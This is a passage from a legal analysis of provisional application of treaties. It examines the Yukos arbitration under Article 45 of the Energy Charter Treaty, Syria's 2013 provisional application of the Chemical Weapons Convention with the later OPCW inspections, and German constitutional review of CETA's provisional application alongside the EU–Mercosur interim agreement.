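A state's law might permit provisional application but allow only national courts to decide pipeline disputes. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the state would still have to arbitrate with a foreign pipeline owner. The article-by-article reading would let it refuse arbitration, but if it expropriated the pipeline, it would still owe compensation under the treaty, which the owner would have to seek in that state's own courts.

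The tribunal chose the all-or-nothing reading. The Dutch lawyer Bitter explains in *The Arbitration Option in Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty* that it relied first on the wording. Each signatory agrees to apply "this Treaty", meaning all of it, so "such provisional application" must also refer to the whole treaty. The tribunal also thought that letting each state's domestic law determine the content of its international duties would defeat the treaty's purpose and conflict with the nature of international law. States could agree to that, but only in clear language, which the tribunal did not find in Article 45.

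The District Court chose the article-by-article reading. It stressed the words "to the extent", which suggest that a state may be able to apply only part of the treaty. It also noted that the clause mentions regulations, which are unlikely to forbid provisional application itself. Article 45(2) uses nearly the same limit for Part VII alone, where it can only refer to conflicts with particular provisions.

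On the text alone, the District Court had the better argument. Under the all-or-nothing reading, a state's law either permits provisional application or forbids it, which makes the words "to the extent" almost redundant. The limitation clause would also largely duplicate the opt-out, which was already available to states that could not accept provisional application.

The tribunal's stronger argument was the practical one that, on the article-by-article reading, nobody could know what a signatory had agreed to without comparing every article with that state's constitution, statutes and regulations. An investor deciding whether to build a pipeline would have to do this for a foreign legal system. But the negotiators chose to make the duty depend on domestic law, so they must have accepted some of this uncertainty. Bitter observes that the Vienna Convention does not rank wording, context and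 purpose, so its rules of interpretation cannot settle the matter.

On appeal, the shareholders proposed a third reading, which the Court of Appeal adopted: the whole treaty applies provisionally, except for categories of provision that the state's own law excludes from provisional application. This category reading gives meaning to both "such" and "to the extent". The state with the pipeline law would still have to arbitrate, unless it also had a law against provisionally applying arbitration clauses in treaties. Few states are likely to have laws so specific, so the result would usually be the same as on the all-or-nothing reading.

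Nobody had put the category reading to the arbitrators. The Dutch courts allowed it because a court can uphold a tribunal's jurisdiction on grounds the tribunal did not use. The Court of Appeal therefore held Russia to an interpretation the shareholders first proposed more than twenty years after Russia signed.

### What counts as inconsistent

Russia was bound under the all-or-nothing reading, because its law had allowed provisional application since Soviet times. Under the article-by-article reading, the question was whether arbitrating this dispute was "inconsistent" with Russian law. Russia had no statute as plain as the imaginary pipeline law, so the answer depended on what "inconsistent" meant.

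The Hague District Court defined inconsistency with domestic law broadly. A treaty duty was inconsistent if the law prohibited it, provided no basis for it, or rested on principles that it did not fit. The court's summary, *Arbitration awards on multi-billion claims against Russia quashed* (2016), explains that the shareholders were mainly challenging taxes, which are an exercise of public power. The state could submit such a dispute to arbitration only under a legal provision that parliament had approved, and the court found none.

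The tribunal had also tested Article 26 against Russian law on Russia's own reading and found no inconsistency, and the Court of Appeal did the same. The court considered two rules inconsistent if obeying one means breaking the other. It accepted that there may be an inconsistency in other situations, but the mere absence of a domestic rule is not enough. It pointed to Russia's foreign investment laws of 1991 and 1999, which mention international means of settling investment disputes and do not limit them to private-law matters. The government had also raised no problem with the arbitration clause in its 1996 explanatory note to parliament.

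| Ruling | How the limit works | What makes a treaty duty inconsistent | Russia bound to arbitrate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal, 2009 | All or nothing | Nothing in Russian law conflicted with Article 26, even on Russia's reading | Yes |
| District Court, 2016 | Article by article | A prohibition, a missing legal basis or a clash with legal principles | No |
| Court of Appeal, 2020 | By category of provision | A law excluding the category; on Russia's reading, a real conflict of rules | Yes |
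| Supreme Court, 2021 | Leaned towards the category reading but did not decide | A conflict; a missing domestic rule is not enough | Yes |

The Supreme Court thought the category reading was probably correct, but not beyond doubt, since the tribunal and the two lower courts had each interpreted the clause differently. That doubt would have required it to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the answer could not change the outcome. The Court of Appeal had also ruled against Russia on Russia's own reading, and the Supreme Court does not review lower courts' findings about foreign law.

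Russia complained that this alternative ruling was circular. It argued that the Court of Appeal had found a basis for arbitration in Russian law only by treating the Energy Charter Treaty as part of that law, when the question was what Russian law provided without the treaty. The Supreme Court replied that this was the wrong question, because the words "not inconsistent with" require only that the treaty and domestic law do not conflict, not that domestic law contain a matching rule. If a matching rule were required, provisional application would give investors nothing they did not already have.

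This narrower test seems right to that extent, because states usually make treaties to add to their existing law, and a clause that excused every addition would excuse most of the treaty. The District Court's test would nevertheless have served an important purpose by stopping the executive from exposing the state to enormous claims without parliament's approval. The Russian government could itself have avoided that exposure by filing the opt-out declaration that Article 45(2) allowed.

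The oil-sharing agreement of 1974 has a similar clause, and Richard Scott, its official historian, assumed that a government could plead a lack of legislative authority. The Supreme Court's reasoning counts against that assumption, but perhaps not decisively. A state can appear before arbitrators without a statute authorising arbitration, but it may have no lawful way to make a private company ship oil abroad unless parliament has given it the power. The 1974 clause also refers to what is "possible".

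### The end of the Dutch litigation

Russia won one point in 2021. It had accused the shareholders of committing fraud in the arbitration by making false statements and withholding documents, and the Court of Appeal had refused on procedural grounds to consider the accusation. The Supreme Court set aside the judgment for that reason and sent the fraud question to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The Supreme Court's rejection of Russia's arguments about Article 45 was final.

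The Amsterdam judges ruled against Russia in 2024. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal and said this brought "a definitive end" to the case (AP, 2025). It did not discuss the fraud argument in detail because the appeal raised no question important to the consistency or development of the law (*Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*, 2025). OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) estimated that Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest.

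### Collecting the money

The shareholders have to find Russian state property abroad and persuade local courts to let them take it. They have had most success in London. The High Court's *Hulley v Russia* (2026) recounts that an English judge refused Russia immunity in 2023 and that the Court of Appeal upheld her decision in 2025. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* that the English courts also rejected the argument that Russia could not have agreed to arbitrate because it had not ratified the treaty.

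On 2 March 2026 Mr Justice Bright ruled that the shareholders could enforce the awards in England. Russia had alleged fraud and corruption, some of it dating to the privatisation of Yukos in the 1990s. The judge held that even if Russia proved these allegations, they would be a defence only against the arbitration costs of about $50 million (Mondaq, *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*). Russia has appealed. On 22 October the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to provide nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*).

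In October, a federal court in Washington asked the shareholders why it should not wait for an appeals court to decide the same issue in a parallel case (Simson 2026, *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*). The lower court has since paused their suit over their objections (Dreid 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*, published on 9 November).

The Moscow Times reported that by March 2026 the shareholders had recovered about $1.9 million, roughly three cents for every thousand dollars they were owed. Most of it came from selling vodka trademarks, including Stolichnaya and Moskovskaya. The shareholders had first needed a Dutch Supreme Court ruling, in March 2024, to keep the trademarks.

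Ratification would probably not have made Russia more willing to pay, but it would have removed the objection based on Article 45. The tribunal and three Dutch courts took until twelve years after the first ruling on jurisdiction to resolve that objection.

### Writing a limit that courts can apply

A state normally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a provisionally applied treaty. Under guideline 12 of the International Law Commission, however, states can agree to let their own law limit provisional application, and the Commission cites Article 45 as an example. The Commission requires only that the existence of such a limit be "sufficiently clear" in the agreement. Article 45 easily meets this requirement, since nobody in the Yukos case disputed that it contained a limit. Russia's liability depended on how far that limit went, which the parties did dispute.

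The drafters could have avoided much of this by requiring each signatory to list the provisions it could not apply and the laws that prevented it from doing so. The Netherlands did something similar in 1986, when it excluded the paragraph on claims and compensation from its provisional application of the nuclear Assistance Convention. A list takes time to prepare, and negotiators in a hurry may prefer a general formula that lets every government sign at once. But they could let states sign immediately and give them, say, ninety days to submit their lists, after which any unlisted provision would apply in full.

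If drafters keep a general formula, they should at least specify in the treaty itself whether the lack of a domestic power counts as an inconsistency, and whether laws passed after signature count. Russia relied on a 1994 joint statement by the European Union and on comments by Dutch, Finnish and British officials. The Supreme Court gave these no weight because they did not establish that all the treaty's members shared Russia's interpretation.

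Drafters also need to choose the length of a tail deliberately. Twenty years makes sense for pipelines and power stations, which their owners cannot move when a government changes its mind, but it removes much of the easy exit that attracts governments to provisional application. Russia's signature in 1994 created duties towards some investors that last until 2029, although its parliament never approved the treaty.

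## Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013: inspections before entry into force

Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally for thirty days in 2013, compared with the almost fifteen years for which Russia provisionally applied the Energy Charter Treaty. Foreign inspectors began work in Syria before the thirty days ended, during a civil war. The Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires each party to declare and destroy any it has. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, verifies compliance.

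### From the attack to the inspectors

On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed civilians in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. Syria had not joined the Convention, so it had no duty under it to give up its chemical weapons. It agreed to give them up under pressure from the United States and Russia, to avoid airstrikes by the United States and its allies, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*.

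The American and Russian foreign ministers settled the terms in Geneva on 14 September, and the two countries' UN ambassadors circulated the framework in *Letter dated 19 September 2013* (Churkin and Power, 2013). It set target dates for inspection and destruction and called for a right to inspect "any and all sites in Syria". Its language of shared goals and expectations suggests a political commitment between the two powers, and Syria did not sign it, so other instruments had to make the terms binding on Syria.

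| Date in 2013 | What happened | Legal basis of Syria's duty to disarm |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | Sarin attack on Ghouta | None |
| 12 September | Syria tells the UN Secretary-General that it intends to apply the Convention provisionally | None yet |
| 14 September | Syria deposits its accession and declares provisional application. The United States and Russia agree on their framework | Provisional application, if the declaration was effective |
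| 19 September | Syria gives details of its chemical agents, munitions and sites | No change |
| 27 September | The OPCW's Executive Council sets a timetable. The UN Security Council adopts resolution 2118 | The resolution, as well as provisional application |
| 1 October | The first inspectors reach Damascus | No change |
| 6 October | Destruction of equipment begins under their supervision | No change |
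| 14 October | The Convention enters into force for Syria | The Convention itself, and the resolution |

The inspectors arrived 41 days after the attack and 17 days after Syria's accession. Without provisional application or the resolution, they would have had to either wait another 13 days for the Convention to bind Syria or enter on the government's invitation alone.

### A declaration that nobody opposed

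Any state may accede to the Convention, which enters into force for that state thirty days later. The text has no clause on provisional application, and the International Law Commission notes that the negotiators never discussed the possibility. Syria nonetheless declared that it would apply the Convention during those thirty days.

The OPCW at first treated Syria's provisional application of the Convention as something the existing parties had to consider. On 13 September the OPCW (2013) announced that it had forwarded Syria's "request" to them, and none objected. Two weeks later its Executive Council, on which 41 of the parties sat, adopted the decision *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2013). The Council noted that the depositary had received "no communications to the contrary" and treated provisional application as giving the Convention "immediate effect" for Syria.

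Eight years later the Commission took a stricter view. Guideline 4 of its Guide requires the other states to accept such a declaration expressly, preferably in writing. Oddly, the Commission gives Syria as its example, although in the same footnote it reports only that neither the parties nor the OPCW objected.

Under the Commission's test, Syria's declaration was probably effective towards the members of the Executive Council, who came close to expressly accepting it when they approved a written decision that relied on it. Its effect is doubtful for the other 148 of the 189 parties the Convention had before Syria joined. It would depend on whether the OPCW's rules allowed the Executive Council to accept the declaration on their behalf.

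The Commission's rule protects a state from gaining a treaty partner merely because it did not reply to a letter. That risk was small here, because the other parties could not have refused Syria's accession and would have had to treat it as a full party from 14 October anyway. Syria's public promise might also have bound Syria without anyone's acceptance, if Syria intended the promise to be binding. It is less clear that the promise would have let the Executive Council give Syria orders before it became a party.

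The OPCW did not treat Syria as a member during those thirty days. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirty-Third Meeting of the Executive Council* (2013) calls it "a State not Party" that attended by invitation. Syria took on the duties of the Convention without a party's standing in the organisation, whereas provisional members of the International Energy Agency could vote on the rules that bound them. The Executive Council stated that neither its invitation nor its decision created a precedent.

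### What each instrument contributed

Accession brought Syria permanently into an existing inspection system, and the declaration of provisional application moved the start forward by up to thirty days. Neither step set the timetable that followed, because the Convention has no fixed destruction deadline for a state that joins after 2007. Such a state must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", and the Executive Council determines the order of destruction and the verification procedures.

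The Executive Council used that power to set short deadlines. Syria had until 4 October to supply the name and quantity of every chemical, the number of munitions of each type, and the coordinates of every site. Its full inventory was due by 27 October, instead of 13 November under the Convention's ordinary rule. B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013) reported that Syria submitted the inventory on 24 October. Inspectors had to start by 1 October and visit every site on Syria's list within thirty days of the decision. Syria had to destroy its production and filling equipment by 1 November, and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014.

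Inspectors were also to visit any site not on Syria's list that a state party identified as part of the programme, unless the OPCW's director-general thought the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. If he reported delay or a lack of cooperation, the Executive Council would meet within 24 hours.

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118 in New York the same evening. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), required Syria to comply with "all aspects" of the OPCW decision. It bound Syria at once because Syria was a UN member. Syria therefore had to admit inspectors even if its declaration had been ineffective, and it could not have escaped that duty by ending provisional application.

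The resolution also supplied powers that the OPCW lacked. Inspectors could demand access to individuals as well as sites, and they received legal immunities at once. The Security Council authorised other states to acquire, transport and destroy Syria's weapons, because the plan was to ship the most dangerous chemicals abroad and the Convention forbids its parties to acquire chemical weapons.

The United States and Russia disagreed about how the Security Council would enforce Syria's obligations. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, called the resolution legally binding and warned that non-compliance would lead to measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. His Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, stressed that the Security Council had not acted under Chapter VII and had authorised no coercion. Both descriptions were accurate. Members must carry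 out the Security Council's decisions whether or not it invokes Chapter VII, but the Council had only promised measures if Syria failed to comply. Imposing them would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

### What Syria declared, and what it kept

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The last chemicals due for removal left the country on 23 June 2014, a week before the deadline for eliminating the whole programme. Their destruction abroad continued until January 2016. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

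Syria's inventory of its chemical weapons was incomplete. By May 2026 the OPCW had raised 26 issues with it and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might also have been connected with them.

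The attacks also continued. Syrian government forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and a chlorine attack followed at Douma in 2018. The United States responded to each with airstrikes, as Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) recounts. A government can lawfully hold chlorine for industrial use and still turn it into a weapon. Sarin has no comparable civilian use, and its use in 2017 means Syria had either hidden some from the inspectors or made more.

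In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria took none of the required steps, and in April 2021 the Convention's parties suspended several of Syria's rights under it. The Security Council never imposed the measures it had promised. In December 2023 Russia's delegate still maintained that Syria had met all its obligations under resolution 2118, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. By then OPCW experts had only just resumed formal consultations with the Syrian authorities about the inventory, after more than two and a half years.

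Access improved after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the inspectors back, and they began visiting the suspected sites in March 2025. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, so the inventory Syria submitted because of that attack had omitted weapons of the same type.

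Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council the find showed "unequivocally" that Assad had lied about having no active programme after 2014. The munitions prove that Syria failed to declare everything it had, but they alone cannot prove that it was still producing weapons, since it could have made them before 2013.

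In June 2026 the new government declared another production facility, two storage facilities and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and in August verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, all empty, the first such destruction since 2014, according to a UN briefing in *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026). In November the Syrian state news agency, SANA (2026), reported that inspectors had identified more equipment probably connected with producing or using chemical weapons.

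The delay has made the remaining work harder. Early in 2026 the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Inspectors have also had to sample decaying buried barrels that contained chemical warfare agents. The OPCW is short of money as well, and its director-general warned in October that it might have to cut back its work in Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

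### Why inspections could start so quickly

The Syrian case shows that intrusive inspections can begin within weeks of a political agreement, but this depended on three conditions that governments could not easily recreate for a new treaty.

The OPCW had carried out inspections in 81 countries since 1997, according to InDepthNews' *Syria Starts Abandoning Chemical Weapons*, so it already had trained staff, working methods and an agreed definition of a chemical weapon. The Executive Council let it rehire former inspectors and asked members for voluntary funding. A regime for inspecting data centres would first have to train staff, develop working methods and agree on definitions.

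Only Syria had to open its sites. The governments that approved the inspections accepted no new inspectors on their own territory, so they had little reason to spend months bargaining over commercial secrets or military bases. Governments would have more reason to bargain over these if the inspections applied equally to all of them.

Syria also agreed under threat of attack and under pressure from its main ally to comply. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state concludes it under a threat of force that violates the UN Charter, so Syria could have tried to challenge its own accession. It did not, and resolution 2118 would have bound it even if a challenge had succeeded.

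The threat of airstrikes did more to make Assad's government accept disarmament than to make it declare its weapons honestly. The government had to surrender enough to avert the strikes. It probably could not have hidden most of its stock, because the United States and Russia had already agreed on an estimate of its size and composition. Smaller caches at sites that foreign governments did not know about were easier to keep.

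From 27 September 2013, inspectors had the right to enter any site in Syria, about as much access as any agreement could give them. They lacked reliable information about where to look and a government willing to help, and more time for drafting would not have provided either. They gained both only after Assad fell, more than eleven years later. The hurried arrangement still removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents from a war zone, where Assad's forces might have used them or other armed groups might have seized them.

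## The EU–Canada trade agreement: a constitutional court sets conditions

In October 2016, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the German government to vote for provisional application of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada, but only on three conditions. The court ruled before provisional application had begun, whereas judges ruled on Russia's provisional application of the Energy Charter Treaty only after investors had claimed billions of dollars.

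### Why the EU applies only part of an agreement

The EU has only the powers its member states have given it. It alone can agree tariffs with another country, but trade agreements now cover other subjects, some of which belong partly or wholly to the states. If an agreement covers both EU and national powers, the EU and all its members usually become parties to it. Such a "mixed agreement" enters into force only after every member state has ratified it. CETA therefore needed ratification by all 28 states that were EU members when it was signed, and Belgium could not ratify without the consent of its regional assemblies.

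Under Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, can authorise provisional application of an agreement before ratification, at the same time as it authorises signature. In a mixed agreement, provisional application covers the subjects within the EU's powers, and the rest applies only after the national parliaments approve it. The European Parliament must consent before the Council concludes a trade agreement, which is the EU's equivalent of ratifying it, but Article 218(5) does not require that consent for provisional application.

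The European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, thought the EU could conclude this kind of agreement alone. Many member states disagreed, and the Commission proposed CETA as a mixed agreement to avoid delaying signature (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016). This choice allowed a quicker signature but made ratification much slower, and it would have made little sense if CETA could not be applied provisionally in the meantime.

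### From signature to application

The Council planned to decide on 18 October 2016, but the Belgian government could not agree because the region of Wallonia had not authorised it to. Wallonia relented on 27 October. The other governments had until 23:59 on 28 October to approve in writing, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October.

Under CETA's Article 30.7, a party that wants to exclude some provisions from provisional application must first notify the other. The other party then has thirty days to object or to name equivalent provisions that it will exclude itself. If it objects, none of the agreement is provisionally applied. The EU therefore could not apply only part of CETA provisionally if Canada objected.

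Under the Council's decision, which the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) reproduces, the EU would provisionally apply CETA's rules on market access and equal treatment for direct investment, where the investor controls the business. It would not apply the rules on fair treatment and expropriation, or the tribunal in which investors could sue governments. No company could therefore use CETA to bring a claim like that of the Yukos shareholders. The Council also excluded a criminal-law provision on filming in cinemas.

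Canada could learn far more from this list than investors could from the Energy Charter Treaty's general formula. But the list was incomplete, because for the chapters on labour, the environment and sustainable development, the Council required only that provisional application "respect the allocation of competences" between the EU and its members. Hungary added that, on subjects where the EU and its members share powers, it would make any necessary changes to its own laws only alongside ratification.

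The European Parliament gave its consent in 2017, and provisional application began on 21 September of that year, almost eleven months after signature. According to the German court, 15 of the 27 remaining member states had ratified CETA by February 2022. Germany was not among them, and neither Canada nor the EU had ratified it either. More member states have very probably ratified since, but one state that has not is enough to keep the agreement provisional, and Article 30.7 sets no end date for provisional application.

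### The challenge in Germany

More than 190,000 people joined four constitutional complaints against CETA. The parliamentary group of the left-wing party Die Linke brought a separate case on behalf of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. They wanted the court to stop the German representative in the Council from voting to sign, provisionally apply or conclude the agreement.

Ordinary citizens could sue over a trade agreement because of how the court interprets the right to vote. In its view, a vote for the Bundestag counts for less if the Bundestag loses powers to a body it cannot control. The complainants argued that CETA had this effect because the EU was agreeing to things its members had never given it power over, and because the agreement set up committees and tribunals with too little democratic control.

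Their main example was the CETA Joint Committee, made up of representatives of the EU and Canada. It could amend the protocols and annexes, which account for most of the agreement's length, possibly without the parties' approval. No member state had a seat of its own. Decisions required the EU's agreement, but the other member states could generally outvote Germany in the Council when it set the EU's position.

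### Which mistake would be worse

The court heard the case on 12 October and ruled the next day. In urgent proceedings it compares the harm of blocking a lawful act with the harm of allowing an unlawful one, and does not normally consider who is likely to win.

When a challenge concerns parliament's approval of a treaty, the court may also make a preliminary review of the merits, because a later ruling cannot undo ratification. It declined to do so here for two reasons. The Council had not yet settled which parts of the agreement to exclude from provisional application, and Germany could end provisional application at any time by written notice, so a final ruling would not come too late. Germany's right to end it therefore made it easier for the judges to let provisional application begin.

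The court thought that if it wrongly blocked the vote, the whole agreement might fail. The damage would probably be irreversible, and it would be more political than economic because other countries would regard Germany and the EU as less reliable partners.

Wrongly allowing provisional application could also do serious harm. The judges thought the EU probably lacked power over portfolio investment (buying shares without controlling the company), investment protection, maritime transport, professional qualifications and labour protection. They also could not rule out that the agreement's committees violated the democratic core of the constitution, which even a constitutional amendment cannot change. But the government could avoid these harms with safeguards, so the court rejected the applications to block the agreement, on condition that the government put the safeguards in place.

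### The three conditions

The Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *Applications for a preliminary injunction in the “CETA” proceedings unsuccessful* (2016), lists what the government had to ensure. Most of the response is in the Council of the EU's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* (2016), a collection of 38 statements for the Council's minutes.

| Condition | Response by 28 October 2016 |
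|---|---|
| Provisional application covers only what is indisputably within the EU's powers | The Council excluded investment protection, investor tribunals and portfolio investment. On transport, qualifications and labour, it declared that its decision did not "prejudge" who held the power |
| Joint Committee decisions have enough democratic legitimacy until the court's final ruling | Member states would settle the EU's position by common accord on matters within their powers. The Commission did not intend to propose amendments or binding interpretations before the ruling |
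| Germany can end provisional application unilaterally | Germany declared, in letters to the Council and Canada, that it could |

The opponents went back to court, arguing that this was not enough. On 7 December the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that the government had met all three conditions, though it had to interpret some of the statements generously. It acknowledged that the Council had not expressly excluded the maritime chapter, but assumed "for now" that the statement on transport covered it. As worded, the promise of common accord applied only to matters within national powers. But the court reasoned that the Joint Committee could not decide such matters during provisional application, so the promise would be pointless unless it covered all the committee's decisions.

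The court gave its final ruling on 9 February 2022, after CETA had been provisionally applied for more than four years. It rejected the complaints about provisional application as manifestly unfounded and those about signature and conclusion as inadmissible. It found that the exclusions and statements had kept the Council's decision within the EU's powers. It still doubted that the Joint Committee had enough democratic legitimacy, but did not have to decide the question because the committee's decisions required Germany's consent during provisional application.

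By then the EU's Court of Justice had taken a wider view of the EU's powers. In a 2017 opinion on a similar agreement with Singapore, it found that almost all of the agreement fell within the EU's exclusive powers, including maritime transport, professional qualifications and labour protection. The exceptions were investment other than direct investment and the procedure for investors' claims against member states. The German judges held that this made no difference, because they had to assess the Council's decision as it stood in October 2016.

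### Can one state leave alone?

The third condition is the oddest part of the judgment, which IISD's *Only a Brief Pause for Breath* calls "Solomonic, but somehow puzzling". The court required the government to secure an interpretation of CETA that the court itself admitted "does not appear to be authoritative".

Under Article 30.7, "a Party" may end provisional application by written notice to "the other Party", and this takes effect on the first day of the second month after the notice. A notice sent on 10 March would take effect on 1 May. Germany is a party to CETA in its own right, which supports the government's reading. But "the other Party" suggests only two sides, and the agreement defines the parties as Canada and an "EU Party" consisting of the EU, its member states or both, depending on who has power over the matter. Under the same article, the EU also sends the notices to Canada.

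The court's first condition makes the third harder to satisfy. If provisional application covers only the EU's powers, the EU is applying the agreement, and Germany has little of its own to stop applying. Tariffs show the practical difficulty. The EU has a single external tariff and no customs checks between its members, so if Germany restored its old duty on a Canadian product, importers could avoid it by bringing the product in through Rotterdam.

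In practice, a state that wanted to end provisional application for itself would probably have to get the whole EU to end it. The Council promised something close to this. If ratification fails "permanently and definitively" because of a constitutional court's ruling, or after other constitutional processes are complete and the government has given formal notice, provisional application "must be and will be terminated". The Council would take the necessary steps "in accordance with EU procedures", which presumably include a decision in which other governments take part.

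Germany, Austria and Poland each declared that they could use the exit right themselves, but they added the same reference to EU procedures. The German court saw no sign that these words restricted Germany's right. Another government could reasonably argue that they do, since a right that depends on a Council decision is not unilateral. Canada might also object, because Germany cannot settle the meaning of a shared text in a letter of its own. In its 2022 order, the court still described termination by Germany as a last resort, but it did not explain whether termination would end CETA for Germany alone or for all parties.

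The Council's promise also takes effect only once the government concerned notifies the Council. If a national parliament votes against CETA, a government that supports the agreement can therefore wait or try another vote. Belgium limited its own discretion. If one of its regions or communities definitively refuses to ratify, the federal government must notify the Council within a year.

### Voting after the agreement has started

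A parliament that votes on an agreement five years after it starts can no longer refuse it and leave things as they were. By then, companies have made plans around the lower tariffs, and a refusal could end those tariffs for the whole EU and Canada. The Greens in the European Parliament anticipated this problem in a letter of 18 October 2016, which asked for the Council to suspend its decisions on CETA because nobody could guarantee that every member state would be able to ratify (Greens/EFA, 2016).

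The German court's weighing of harms strengthens this objection. The court thought that merely delaying the start of the agreement would do lasting damage to Germany's reputation. Ending it after years of application would presumably do more damage. A member of the Bundestag who accepted that reasoning would find it hard to vote no, even if the agreement looked very bad, because of the expected harm to Germany's reputation.

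Defenders of provisional application can reply that elected representatives did vote first, because the EU waited for the European Parliament's consent. The Council also held back the investor tribunals, which cannot start until every member state has ratified. National parliaments can therefore still decide on the tribunals before anyone depends on them.

Excluding the tribunals from provisional application protects parliaments' say over them but does less to protect their say over the rest of CETA. A parliament votes on the whole agreement, so it cannot reject the tribunals and approve the tariff cuts. If it votes no and its government notifies the Council, both are supposed to end. A parliament that dislikes only the tribunals does better by never voting, which keeps them out and leaves the tariff cuts in place. This may suit many governments, but it lets an agreement stay provisional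 for years without most of its opponents or supporters having to defend a vote.

### Mercosur: application before Parliament's consent

The EU's agreement with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, members of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, has tested the first part of that reply. *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement* (Dimitrakos 2026) explains that the text was planned as one mixed agreement but became two treaties after more than 25 years of talks. Every EU member state must ratify the partnership agreement. The interim trade agreement contains essentially the same trade obligations, but the EU is the only European party, so no national parliament in the EU has to ratify it. The Court of Justice's opinion on the Singapore agreement makes such a split easier to defend, because it placed nearly all trade subjects within the EU's exclusive powers.

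| | Canada | Mercosur interim agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council authorises provisional application | 28 October 2016 | 9 January 2026 |
| Signature | 30 October 2016 | 17 January 2026 |
| European Parliament | Consented before application began | Requested a court opinion on 21 January 2026; no vote on consent before application began |
| Provisional application begins | 21 September 2017 | 1 May 2026 |
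| National ratifications needed in the EU | Every member state | None |

The European Parliament voted 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether the two EU–Mercosur agreements are compatible with the EU treaties (European Parliament, *Resolution seeking an opinion from the Court of Justice*, 2026). Parliament doubted whether the Commission could create a separate interim agreement when the Council had authorised talks on a mixed one in 1999 (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Supporters of the referral also accused the Commission of splitting the text to deny national parliaments a say (Dnews, *Το Ευρωπαϊκό Κοινοβούλιο «παγώνει» τη συμφωνία Mercosur*).

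The referral suspended the Parliament's vote on consent. Dnews reported that the Commission had told members of the Parliament in several emails that it would not apply the agreement early while the court considered it. The Council had already given the authorisation that Article 218(5) requires, and asking for the Parliament's consent first was a custom. On the day of the referral, however, the Greek outlet Sofokleous10's *Μπορεί η Κομισιόν να παρακάμψει το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο και να εφαρμόσει τη Mercosur;* (2026) assumed that the Commission would have to ask, as had happened with Canada. On 27 February, a day after Argentina and Uruguay completed their ratifications, the Commission announced that it would apply the agreement provisionally (White & Case's *EU to provisionally apply EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement pending CJEU opinion* (2026)).

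The Parliament had asked whether the agreement was lawful, and the Commission started applying it without waiting for the answer. The Parliament had not rejected the agreement, however. Manfred Weber, who leads the centre-right group there, argued that members had voted on a procedural question and taken no position on the agreement itself. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told Euronews (2026) that exporters needed the new opportunities.

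Poland asked the Court of Justice on 10 May to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. It argued that the EU institutions had abused their powers, and that cheap farm imports would endanger health and ruin European farmers. On 29 September the court's vice-president refused to suspend the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application to suspend*, 2026). The vice-president found that Poland had produced no specific evidence that farmers would go out of business before the final judgment, and that the EU could still block unsafe food. Even if the decision was unlawful, that alone did not prove serious and irreparable damage.

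Because Poland failed to show urgency, the vice-president did not have to weigh the competing interests or assess the strength of Poland's legal case. The German court had also declined to stop provisional application, but it required safeguards in return. Poland obtained no safeguards, and its main case is still pending.

The court may not answer the Parliament's question until the end of 2027, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Acordo Mercosul-UE só deve ter chancela de tribunal europeu* (2026). The agreement would then have been applied for about twenty months before the Parliament could vote on it. The Council kept the most contested part of CETA out of provisional application, but the EU is already applying the Mercosur agreement's provisions on the farm imports that Poland objects to most.

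## What national constitutions allow a government to do before ratification

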